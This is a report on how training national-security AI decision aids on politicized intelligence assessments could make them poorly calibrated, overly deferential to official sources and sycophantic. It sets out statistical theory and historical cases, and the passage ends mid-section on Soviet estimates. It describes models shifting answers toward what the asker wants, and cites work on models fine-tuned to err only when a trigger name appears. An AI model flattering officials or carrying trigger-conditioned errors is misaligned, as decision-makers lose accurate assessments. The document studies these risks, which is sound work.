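# Training national security AI decision aids on politicized intelligence records

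## Intelligence records, decision aids and the three behaviors at issue

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign governments, armed groups and weapons programs, and write assessments for the officials who make decisions. Some agencies now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to summarize reporting, and the CIA plans to have models help draft judgments. An agency that wants a model to write like its analysts can train it on their past assessments. But some of those assessments were slanted toward what a president or a general wanted to read, and a model trained on them may learn the slant along with the style. It could then give probabilities that don't match how often things happen, rely too heavily on official sources, or agree with whoever is asking.

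### From raw reporting to finished intelligence

A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot walk around an enemy's missile site. Martin, who wrote *AI and expertise* under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, therefore describes intelligence as a service to which decision-makers delegate part of their observation and interpretation.

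Intelligence work conventionally has five stages, which The Cipher Brief lists as collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination. Collection yields raw reporting, such as an intercepted call, a satellite photograph or a case officer's account of a meeting with a source. The former CIA analyst Curlee (2026) explains in *What They Want to Hear* that a report from the field comes with a description of the source and caveats about reliability. At this stage, nobody has yet weighed the report against the rest of the collection.

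Analysts compare each new report with everything else the agency holds, decide how much weight to give it, and write down what is happening and what will probably happen next. Reviewers check the draft, and analysts who disagree can put an alternative view in a footnote. The finished intelligence goes to policy officials, military commanders and operational staff, and the most consequential judgments go into the President's Daily Brief. The National Intelligence Council, the most senior analytic body, writes assessments that express a consensus across agencies. *Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) recounts that Congress required in 1992 that such analysis be objective and independent of political considerations. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the analytic standards.

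A finished assessment thus records what an institution concluded, usually before anyone could know whether the conclusion was right, so it is a good example of how analysts write but may be wrong about the facts.

### What the agencies have announced

The CIA's chief technologist told Fortune (2024) that the agency used language models mainly for summarization, because no analyst of open sources could digest all the media it collects each day. By 2026, the agency also planned to use AI to help draft judgments. In a speech on April 9, 2026, Deputy Director Michael Ellis promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards" without doing the analysts' thinking for them, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Key judgments are an assessment's main conclusions, and tradecraft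 refers to the profession's working methods. Ellis added that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Under this plan, officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Accounts of that first report differ in how strongly they describe AI's role. Government Executive says AI generated it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. Neither Government Executive nor Semafor identifies its subject, its readers or the model used, so it could have been anything from a routine digest to a contested political judgment. Semafor adds that all of the agency's analytic platforms should have AI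 coworkers within two years.

By July 2026 the CIA had also reorganized its technology and acquisition offices around AI and quantum computing, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). Director John Ratcliffe argued that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

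The Defense Department, which has its own intelligence agencies, is also adopting AI. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes whose intended uses include military intelligence. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract documents, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit with many pages heavily redacted. In May 2026, *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported agreements covering classified systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that his company's deal excluded defense intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency unless the parties modified the contract, but The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not released the text.

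Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) spoke in September to officials who were using "government-tuned" versions of commercial models on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. One official had required staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in.

### Whether agencies train on their own assessments

No US agency appears to have said publicly whether it fine-tunes models on its own past assessments. The idea dates to at least April 2024, when Usher, Kurata and colleagues, in *Intelligence Innovation*, urged agencies to license commercial models and fine-tune them on the agencies' own datasets. AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, an article by a US Army program manager, describes training on "vast, curated libraries of classified data" as though it were already under way, but does not name an agency or system.

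In March 2026, however, at least the Pentagon was still discussing secure environments where companies could train military versions of their models on classified material, which would be a new development, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed in OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. According to The Decoder's summary, models could until then read classified data but not learn from it, and the department planned to test performance with unclassified data first.

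The MIT Technology Review account deserves more weight than the AFCEA article because it rests on a defense official's description of a specific plan, while the article describes a general method. But the account's examples are surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which are quite different from the finished products of the CIA or the National Intelligence Council. The "government-tuned" models of September may be a first result of that plan, or they may equally have been tuned only on unclassified military vocabulary.

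### How politicization gets into a record

A politicized record is an assessment whose conclusion, confidence or choice of evidence reflects what a decision-maker wanted. Policymakers may properly choose the questions and dispute the answers, but politicization begins when their preferences determine the answers. Curlee sorts politicization into four forms and discusses a fifth, self-censorship, throughout her account without giving it a separate heading. She does not discuss training data, but how each form works determines what it would leave in an archive.

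| Form | Example | Likely trace in an archive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation: a superior changes the conclusion | Gen. William Westmoreland reduced estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam in 1967 over a CIA analyst's objection | A wrong figure, perhaps with the objection on file |
| Indirect pressure: repeated taskings and access signal the wanted answer | Pressure under Presidents Nixon and Ford to harden estimates of Soviet strategic forces | Confident text with no instruction behind it |
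| Selective use of reporting: officials promote what suits them and bypass the analysts | Fabricated reporting on Iraqi weapons reached the public in 2002–03 while dissents stayed classified | Sound and unsound documents side by side |
| Retaliation: leaders punish people for unwelcome conclusions | The director of national intelligence removed the council's acting chair in 2025 after an assessment on Venezuela | The unwelcome assessment, then milder ones or none |
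| Self-censorship: analysts soften or withhold a judgment because they expect trouble | Curlee, a junior analyst in Baghdad in 2005, gave way and printed a briefing after a general deleted its graph of rising attacks | A blander text, or a gap |

The Baghdad case is a mixture, since the general made the deletions and the analyst kept quiet. Curlee judges direct manipulation to be the easiest form to recognize and perhaps the rarest, and the indirect form to be probably the hardest to prove. If she is right, an agency that cleaned its archive before training would find the cases with clear evidence of manipulation and leave the others in.

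Analysts can also introduce slant themselves. Warner cites a CIA history of the agency's Vietnam-era estimates of arms shipments through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. According to that history, some analysts did not want to give the military an excuse to widen the war, and this reinforced their error. Their slant ran against what the White House wanted, so it falls outside the definition above, but fine-tuning would pass it on to a model just as readily.

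No agreed list of politicized assessments exists either. Curlee, who served on the National Security Council under Presidents Biden and Trump, is a severe critic of the second Trump administration. The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and the CIA gave the same reason for retracting 19 finished products.

### Three routes from a record to a model

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct route. A developer takes a working model, gives it an input such as a set of raw reports, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the assessment analysts actually wrote becomes more probable. For an input x and a target text made up of the words y₁ to y_T, training lowers the quantity

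L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the analysts' next word. The formula has a place for what the analysts wrote and none for what happened afterwards. If the target text expresses high confidence that a weapons program exists, training pushes the model toward that conclusion and that confidence, whatever inspectors find later.

In preference training, the model writes drafts, reviewers rank them or approve some and return others, and training makes the kind of draft they favored more likely. The AFCEA article describes cleared analysts correcting the model and ranking its answers. Politicization could enter the model this way even if the agency never gave it access to its archive. If managers return drafts that will annoy the White House and approve those that will not, their approvals give the model a record of which conclusions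 are politically acceptable.

Retrieval gives a model access to old reports without changing its weights. When an analyst asks a question, software searches a store of documents and adds the closest matches to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. The AFCEA article treats this as the main safeguard against invented facts, because the system must find and cite documents. A citation lets the analyst see where a claim came from, but it doesn't show that the cited assessment was right, and a politicized assessment may look as authoritative as any other.

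The difference between retrieval and fine-tuning matters most when an agency withdraws an assessment. Deleting the file from the search store keeps it out of new prompts. But if the model was fine-tuned on the assessment, its weights have already changed, and someone has to retrain or otherwise correct the model to remove the effect.

A single system can combine all three, as the one in the AFCEA article does, and the system's output can become part of its input. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), a concept paper in the CIA's journal, proposes teams of people and AI systems that keep refining their insights as new intelligence arrives. If approved drafts from such a team became training examples, a slant in early drafts could reappear in later ones and seem to be supported by precedent.

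### Calibration, source deference and sycophancy

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a model gives each of a hundred governments a 70% chance of surviving the year, about seventy should survive.

The Brier score measures how close individual forecasts come to the outcomes. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

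Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A model that assigns a 90% probability that a weapons program exists scores 0.01 if the program exists and 0.81 if it does not. At 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36 respectively. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the mismatch between probability and frequency. The evaluator sorts N forecasts into bins of similar probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability p̄ and the share of events that happened ō, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts n in its bin:

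ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |p̄_b − ō_b|

Suppose a decision aid makes 100 judgments about whether ceasefires will hold for six months. It gives 60 ceasefires a 90% chance of holding, and 45 of them (75%) hold. It gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 22 of them (55%) hold. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, and the Brier score is 0.226. Changing the stated probabilities to 75% and 55% would eliminate the calibration error but lower the Brier score only to about 0.21, because most of that score comes from not knowing which ceasefires will fail. A model that answered 67%, the overall rate, every time would also have a calibration error of zero, but a commander could not use it to judge which ceasefires were more likely to hold.

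Both measures require outcomes, but an archive of assessments mostly contains conclusions. Suppose analysts concluded that a weapons program existed in 90 of 100 similar cases, but one existed in only 60. A model that gives a 90% probability in each case would be perfectly calibrated against the archive while overestimating the true rate by 30 percentage points.

Source deference means adopting a claim because an official or trusted source made it. Some deference is reasonable, since officials often know more than outsiders, but it is a fault when the source's track record does not justify the extra belief. For example, a model might assign 40% probability to the claim that a border clash began with an ambush when it reads the claim in a paragraph from a local newspaper, and 85% when the identical paragraph comes from a defense ministry. If the ministry's past claims about such clashes have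 been no more accurate than the newspaper's, the additional 45 percentage points are unwarranted deference.

Sycophancy is shifting toward the view of the person asking when the evidence does not support it. It is triggered by a preference cue, which is anything in a prompt or document that shows which conclusion a decision-maker wants. The wording of a question can be enough. In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who issued the tasking, writes that the question matched almost word for word the condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The council did not give the White House the answer it wanted. Given the same reporting, a sycophantic model would assign a higher probability to Venezuelan direction when asked that question than when asked a neutral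 one.

Deference depends on where a document came from, whereas sycophancy depends on who is asking. The two are hard to separate when the same ministry supplies the reporting and requests the assessment, so a test has to vary the source and the asker independently.

### Evidence in place of a direct experiment

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a language model on real politicized intelligence and then measured any of these behaviors, so an answer has to draw on related evidence. Statistical theory covers what a model learns when its labels follow decisions already made. Inquiries into intelligence failures document how real assessments written entirely by people went wrong. Analytic standards and scored forecasts help establish how reliable ordinary assessments are. Laboratory experiments provide the closest evidence on mechanism, measuring calibration, deference and sycophancy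 directly but on other material. Deployed systems in other fields are closest in setting, and they show what happens when software learns from an institution's past decisions.

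## What theory predicts when labels follow decisions

A model fine-tuned on past assessments learns to predict what analysts would write, so it can match their judgments perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Its error depends on whether the training data show what leaders wanted and whether anyone later checked the facts.

### The label as a function of evidence and preference

In machine learning, a label is the answer that a training example teaches. Let x stand for the reporting that analysts had, and let q(x) be the probability of the event given that reporting, which is what an honest and skilled analyst would state. Let c equal 1 if leaders are committed to the conclusion "yes" and 0 if they are not. The probability r in the finished assessment is then

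r = q(x) + b(x)·c

where b(x) is the amount by which commitment raises the report. If the records contain only "yes" or "no", r is the share of such cases in which analysts wrote "yes", and the results below still hold.

There are good reasons to expect b to be above zero. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay on relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers, argues that leaders who need intelligence to win a public debate push analysts to go beyond the data. The resulting estimates play down ambiguous evidence and sound unusually certain. Agencies are slow to revisit these estimates, so one inflated judgment may recur in several later assessments, and a model trained on them would learn from the same error more than once.

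Economic theory predicts some shading of reports even when nobody applies pressure. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the supervisor judges their work subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* illustrates this with a boss who has a rough estimate of some quantity and pays an employee to find a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. An employee who can guess that estimate therefore gains by moving the report toward it. Intelligence analysts often work under similar conditions, since the truth about a foreign program may emerge years later or never.

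Computer scientists call the resulting problem label bias. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) give the example of students with equal potential whose university grades differ by gender. Similarly, in an intelligence archive, leaders' commitment to a decision would change the recorded answer without changing the underlying fact.

### What training recovers

Suppose a model must give a single probability f to all cases that look the same to it, and let m be the average label in those cases. The average squared gap between the prediction and the labels is

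E[(f − r)²] = (f − m)² + Var(r)

Only the first term depends on f, so training pushes f toward m. The fine-tuning formula given earlier is a form of log loss, which for a yes-or-no answer is

−[m log f + (1 − m) log(1 − f)]

The slope of expected log loss is (f − m) / [f(1 − f)], which is zero only at f = m, so it leads to the same answer. A fully trained model therefore estimates how often the institution would say "yes", or the average probability it would state.

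What m contains depends on the model's input:

With the cue: f(x, c) = q(x) + b(x)·c

Without the cue: f(x) = q(x) + b(x)·P(c = 1 | x)

If analysts made only random mistakes in both directions, the mistakes would average out and m would equal q(x). Politicization is a systematic error, so it doesn't average out, and a larger archive only gives the model a more precise estimate of the slanted figure.

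There is evidence that language models come to match their training data in roughly this way. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model puts 70% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, for example, lowering that confidence would reduce its loss, so training should make that change. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions and found that base models, which have only been trained to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions and step-by-step reasoning before answering each broke the calibration.

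Their definition measures calibration against a particular set of answers. In an intelligence archive, those answers are the analysts' conclusions, not the facts. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes the same problem in medicine, where a model can be well calibrated to doctors' diabetes diagnoses and still underestimate patients' chances of having diabetes. A deployed decision aid would probably also have been trained to follow instructions, so it might not be calibrated even to the archive.

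### A worked example

Suppose an event, such as a suspected weapons site turning out to be real, happens in 30% of cases. In half the cases leaders are committed to "yes", and their commitment is unrelated to the truth. Analysts report "yes" 70% of the time in those cases and 30% of the time in the others. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) represents the errors of earlier decision-makers as rates of flipped labels. In its notation, the reported rate is (1 − β)q + β, where q is the honest rate of "yes" answers and β is the share of honest "no" answers changed to "yes". Raising the rate from 30% to 70% requires β = 4/7, or about 57%, which is a large slant.

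A model whose input does not reveal the commitment predicts the average, 50%, every time. A model that can read the commitment predicts 70% or 30% and matches the records exactly. For a forecast p of an event with true probability q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which gives these results:

| Forecaster | Leaders committed | Leaders not committed | Average squared gap from the records | Brier score on real events | Brier score after subtracting 20 points |
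|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 30% | 30% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Model without the cue | 50% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Model with the cue | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Ranking the models by how well they fit the records gives the exact reverse of ranking them by accuracy. A developer who set aside some old assessments for testing and chose the model that best reproduced them would choose the worst forecaster.

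Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove when extra information makes a model worse. Suppose two models train on a flawed substitute for the truth, and only one has an additional piece of information. If the predictions of the model with the extra information have a zero or negative correlation with the truth among cases that otherwise look alike, the model without it is at least as accurate, and more accurate if the information changes any predictions. Here the commitment changes the prediction by 40 points and has no relation to the truth, so the theorem applies. The paper also shows that more information generally helps if the labels differ from the truth only by independent random error.

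However, leaders sometimes commit to a conclusion because they know something relevant. If the reports stay the same but events happen in 40% of cases when leaders are committed and 20% when they are not, both models score 0.25. If commitment is more informative than that, reading it improves the forecasts, even though 70% is still too high. So whether an agency should hide the preference cue from a model depends partly on how often its leaders have been right, which no one can determine from the archive of assessments alone.

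### Why recalibration stops working

Subtracting 20 points from every forecast fully corrects the model without the cue, because its forecasts are all too high by that amount. The model with the cue improves only to 0.25. Its 70% forecasts fall to 50%, which is still too high, and its accurate 30% forecasts fall to 10%.

The agency could make a finer correction by checking how often events happened at each stated probability. In this example, 30% of the events forecast at 70% happened, so replacing every 70% with 30% would give a score of 0.21. This works only because every 70% in the example is inflated, while real archives also contain 70% forecasts that are not.

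Suppose half of the model's 70% forecasts are honest, and the true probability of those events is 70%. The other half are politicized, and the true probability is 30%. Overall, 50% of the events happen, so the correction changes every 70% forecast to 50%. That is 20 points too high for the politicized cases and 20 points too low for the honest ones.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate the Brier score into three parts that make the problem visible. Let s be the stated probability, h the share of events that happen among all forecasts stated at s, and q the true probability given the evidence:

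Brier score = E[(s − h)²] + E[(h − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

For the mixed 70% forecasts, this is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.29. The first term is miscalibration, which recalibration can remove. The second, called grouping loss, arises because cases with different true probabilities received the same forecast, and adjusting the stated number cannot reduce it. The third is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who uses all the evidence.

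After the correction, the score is 0.25 and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since half of the events forecast at 50% happen. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) explains that, in language models' confidence scores, errors in opposite directions cancel within a single confidence level. A calibration chart could therefore look good even if the forecast on every politicized question were off by 20 points. Telling the cases apart requires information beyond the forecast, such as a record of whether leaders had already committed.

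### Institutional priors and learned responses to the reader

The model without the cue has acquired an institutional prior, an expectation it learned from an organization's records and applies before weighing the evidence in a new case. It gives 50% to every reader, including one with no stake in the answer. The model with the cue is sycophantic because it gives an unbiased estimate of 30% to a neutral reader but 70% to a reader who reveals that they want a "yes".

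These faults need different tests. Asking the same question on behalf of different officials would show whether a model has learned to adjust its answers to the reader, but not whether its prior is skewed, because the prior affects every version equally. Comparing forecasts from neutral prompts with outcomes would reveal a skewed prior, but a sycophantic model could still pass.

Most real models would probably fall somewhere in between, because archives usually contain some hints of what leaders wanted, such as the date, the country under discussion and the office that requested the assessment. FPRI's essay describes policymakers repeatedly asking the same question before the Iraq war, until some analysts suspected the policymakers wanted a particular answer. If such hints put the probability of commitment at 90%, a model in the worked example would predict 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%. At 10%,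 it would predict 34%.

Laboratory work supports the idea that a model trained with a visible cue learns a response that depends on that cue. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations could usually still find the correct answer. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false answers, the best method closed 89% of the gap between prompts with truthful answers and those with untruthful ones. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that when a training prompt explicitly asks for an unwanted trait, the model may similarly learn to show the trait only when something in the context triggers it.

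A model can learn sycophancy without human reviewers ranking its drafts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, generally added the most, while preference training added little or nothing. The study used ordinary training data, not politicized assessments, so it shows only that imitation can be enough to produce sycophancy.

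### When biased decisions produce unbiased findings

Agencies also hold records of what people found after a decision, such as inspectors' reports. Training on these can have the opposite effect from training on assessments. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) derives this result in a model of police searches. An officer knows some facts that go into the database, such as a pedestrian's age and location, and others that do not, such as the pedestrian's behavior. The officer searches anyone whose probability of carrying contraband, given all these facts, is above a threshold. A biased officer uses a lower threshold for Black pedestrians.

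If a developer trains an algorithm to predict whom officers searched, more bias among officers against Black pedestrians leads to higher predictions for them, so the algorithm inherits the bias. If the developer trains it to predict what the searches found, more bias leads to lower predictions for Black pedestrians, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. An unbiased officer searches only people whose behavior looks suspicious, and often finds something. A biased officer also searches Black pedestrians who gave little cause for suspicion, and those searches usually find nothing.

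The same reasoning applies to weapons inspections. Suppose that sites in two countries look identical in the recorded evidence. In each country, half the sites also arouse an experienced officer's suspicion for reasons nobody writes down. Of these suspicious sites 60% hold weapons, compared with 10% of the rest, so the true rate in both countries is 35%. Leaders order inspections only of suspicious sites in country B, but they distrust country A and order inspections everywhere. A model that has only the recorded evidence and the country would learn the following:

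| What the model predicts | Cases in the training data | Country A (distrusted) | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether leaders ordered an inspection | All sites | 100% | 50% |
| Whether inspectors found weapons | Inspected sites only | 35% | 60% |
| Whether inspectors found weapons, with uninspected sites counted as empty | All sites | 35% | 30% |

Countries A and B are equally dangerous, but training on the leaders' decisions makes A look twice as suspicious as B. Training on inspected sites makes A look much safer than B. The forecast is then correct for A but 25 points too high for B, so reversing the bias does not make the model accurate. Counting uninspected sites as empty brings back some of the original bias, because the leaders' choices again affect the label.

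Rambachan and Roth checked their results with New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They simulated different degrees of police bias by treating some real searches as if they hadn't happened, and withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithms. As the simulated bias grew, the algorithm trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half of the population. Algorithms trained on the search decisions, or on data that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more Black pedestrians in that half.

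Bias reversal depends on an accurate record of the outcome. If police officers planted evidence or ignored it, the record of what they found would be biased too. Decision-makers must also use facts that are missing from the data, and their bias must take the form of a different threshold for one group. The threshold can be lower, as in police searches, or higher, as when a biased manager hires only the strongest applicants from a group. An archive of finished assessments fails the first condition because its labels are the institution's own judgments. The theory therefore predicts that a model trained on such an archive will inherit the institution's bias. Reversal becomes possible only where someone independent of the assessment, such as an international inspector, established what was there.

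Deleting the name of the country or the president from each document would not necessarily help. Rambachan and Roth show that an algorithm without access to race behaves exactly like one with access if the remaining data reveal race perfectly. If the data reveal it only partly, removing race can widen or narrow the gap between groups.

### Threats that nobody can verify

Inspections produce what statisticians call selective labels, which are outcomes known only for cases where an earlier decision led someone to look or act. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes the problem. A decision-maker chooses D = 1 or D = 0 using both recorded and unrecorded facts, and the data contain the true outcome only if D = 1. Bail is the usual example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that when a defendant stays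 in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime.

Military strikes, by contrast, leave labels missing for the threats that were acted on, because a strike destroys the means of checking the threat. On August 20, 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. A major reason was the reported detection of EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX but also pesticides and medicines. After such a strike, investigators can examine rubble and interview staff, but they cannot observe what the factory would have made.

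If leaders bomb the suspicious half of the sites in country B and later learn the truth about the other half, a model trained only on the surviving sites would estimate a rate of 10%. If the agency counts every bombed site as a confirmed threat, the model's estimate is 55%. If it counts them all as empty, the estimate is 5%. The true rate is 35%, but the archive is consistent with anything from 5% to 55%, and more cases of the same kind would not narrow the range. If leaders were so committed to war that they bombed every site, the archive would provide no information about the true rate.

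The US campaign against suspected drug boats poses this problem on a larger scale. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Completes 65th Lethal Strike on Suspected Smuggling Boat* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the latest strike had destroyed the vessel and killed its occupants. By August, strikes in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific had killed more than 200 people (CBS News, *U.S. military destroys alleged drug-smuggling boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 2 people*, 2026). Turse's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official conceded that one of the boats may have been carrying victims of human trafficking. If a training set labeled each struck boat a smuggler because the assessment before the strike had done so, a model could learn from that boat to classify similar passengers as smugglers.

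Once a decision aid influences whom to strike, its output affects the next round of training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a lender or court that publishes a model, acts on the cases scoring above a threshold, and observes outcomes only for those cases. With strikes, the high-scoring cases would instead be the ones whose outcomes go unobserved, so evidence of a model's false alarms might never reach its training data. Missed threats can also go uncorrected, but for a different reason. Liao and Naghizadeh note that when a decision-maker wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, nobody can discover the error. Similarly, an agency that wrongly dismisses a threat may stop collecting intelligence on it.

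Missing outcomes also weaken any test of the finished model, because the cases available for scoring are not typical of those people will use it on. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies this problem in medicine, where treatment decisions determine which neurological patients have an observed recovery outcome. It uses ordinary scoring for patients whose outcome is certain, and experts' guesses about what would have happened for the others. An agency could ask outside experts for similar guesses about bombed sites, though experts who had read the original assessments might repeat the errors in them.

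### What the theory leaves out

The formulas assume that training fully minimizes the loss, that each assessment reduces to one probability, and that leaders will commit as often in the future as they did in the past. Real assessments are long texts with arguments, caveats and phrases such as "high confidence", and a model might learn the confident tone more readily than the probabilities. In the worked example, if leaders committed in a tenth of cases instead of half, the institution's average report would fall from 50% to 34%, but a model trained on the old archive without the cue would still predict 50%.

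The largest omission is pretraining, which exposes a language model to a great deal of text about weapons programs, wars and past intelligence failures. Suppose the model's initial forecast is the correct 30%, and brief fine-tuning moves it halfway toward the rates in the archive. Without the cue, the model would then predict 40% and score 0.22. With the cue, it would predict 50% or 30% and score 0.23. Both scores are much closer to the honest forecaster's than the fully trained models' scores are, although actual fine-tuning may not move forecasts so evenly.

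A pretrained model can sometimes correct the mistakes of its teacher, the source of its training labels. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this happens when the model cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. They labeled film reviews with a crude rule based on the words "incredible" and "horrible", then trained a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model. The rule mislabeled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, while the classifier mislabeled only 4% of them. There was no correction on positive reviews, where the rule's error rate was 33% and the classifier's was 35%.

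Politicization that follows an obvious pattern would probably be hard to correct in this way. A language model can easily represent a rule such as "raise the threat when this office asks about this country", and it can follow that rule without making mistakes on other questions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a related result for simpler, linear models. A student model inherits the part of its teachers' errors that it can represent and filters out the rest, so teachers with the same overall accuracy can produce students of very different quality. The paper also shows that disagreement among teachers does not reveal an error they all share. In an intelligence archive, dissenting footnotes would help a model notice where agencies differed, but not where every agency started from the same false assumption. Correcting a shared error requires some cases with independently verified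 answers.

A model may also learn the slant during pretraining. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. When a government publishes a politicized assessment and newspapers repeat it, the claim enters the public text that models learn from. A model's initial forecast on that subject could then be well above 30%, and its agreement with the classified archive would not be independent confirmation.

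## What inquiries into intelligence failures found

The theory assumed that an observer knows which assessments leaders influenced and by how much. For real archives, most of that knowledge comes from official inquiries and histories written after something went wrong. The best-documented cases range from a troop count kept low on generals' orders to an error about Iraq that nobody seems to have ordered.

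### The enemy troop count in Vietnam

In 1967 US intelligence agencies disagreed about how many enemy fighters were in South Vietnam. The American military headquarters in Saigon, known as MACV, put the total just under 300,000. CIA analysts thought it was probably about 500,000, and Sam Adams, who had studied the question most closely, estimated 600,000. Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, reconstructed the dispute in a CIA history, using agency files, cables and participants' recollections.

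Most of the gap concerned irregulars, such as guerrillas and part-time village militia. MACV listed 112,760 of them, a number it had not changed in more than a year and a half of fighting. In January 1967 the CIA's estimators thought the documentary evidence pointed to 250,000 or more. MACV had some reasonable arguments for leaving the militia out. Militia members were hard to categorize, intelligence on them was thin, and in MACV's view they added little to the enemy's war effort.

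In their cables, MACV officers gave another reason for leaving out the militia. On August 20, Gen. Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, wrote that counting the militia would bring the enemy total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when the press had been given a figure of about 299,000. He wanted the militia omitted because he expected reporters to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the higher number. MACV had also been predicting that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements, and a higher total would have complicated that claim.

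In September the CIA's George Carver went to Saigon to negotiate. He cabled the agency's director, Richard Helms, that MACV was stonewalling and that its commander, Gen. William Westmoreland, had in effect ordered a ceiling of 300,000. Four days later Carver accepted most of MACV's position. The November estimate listed 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, or 208,000 at most, and gave no number for the militia. The previous year's estimate had been 285,000 to 305,000. The new estimate explained, deep in its text, that its categories had changed and that the enemy's whole organization was considerably larger. At the end of January 1968 the enemy attacked across the country in the Tet Offensive.

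Participants disagree about whether Helms ordered Carver to give in. Helms recalled in 1992 that the agencies had needed an agreed figure and that it hadn't mattered which. A CIA colleague reported that Daniel Graham, the colonel who defended MACV's number, later said that "of course" he had not believed it. Other officers made similar admissions when Westmoreland sued CBS over a documentary about the affair. Moïse, a historian of the dispute, notes that the trial released a huge amount of information. Carver continued to defend the compromise, arguing that the enemy's failure to follow up on Tet showed that the agreed figures were about right.

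A model fine-tuned on the published estimates would learn that enemy strength fell by nearly 100,000 in a year. The estimate doesn't mention the concern about press reaction behind that drop. That concern is recorded in the cables, which a developer collecting finished intelligence would probably leave out. Giving more weight to senior documents would worsen the problem, because the interagency estimate outranked a December 1967 CIA study that still stressed the importance of the militia.

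### Soviet forces and Team B

Pressure on estimates of Soviet nuclear forces lasted for years and involved few explicit orders. In June 1969 President Nixon complained to intelligence officers that four years of projections had significantly underestimated Soviet deployments. Warner quotes him as saying that people were using intelligence "to support conclusions, rather than to arrive at conclusions". Nixon suspected that liberal analysts were slanting the estimates, so he could regard his own pressure as a correction.

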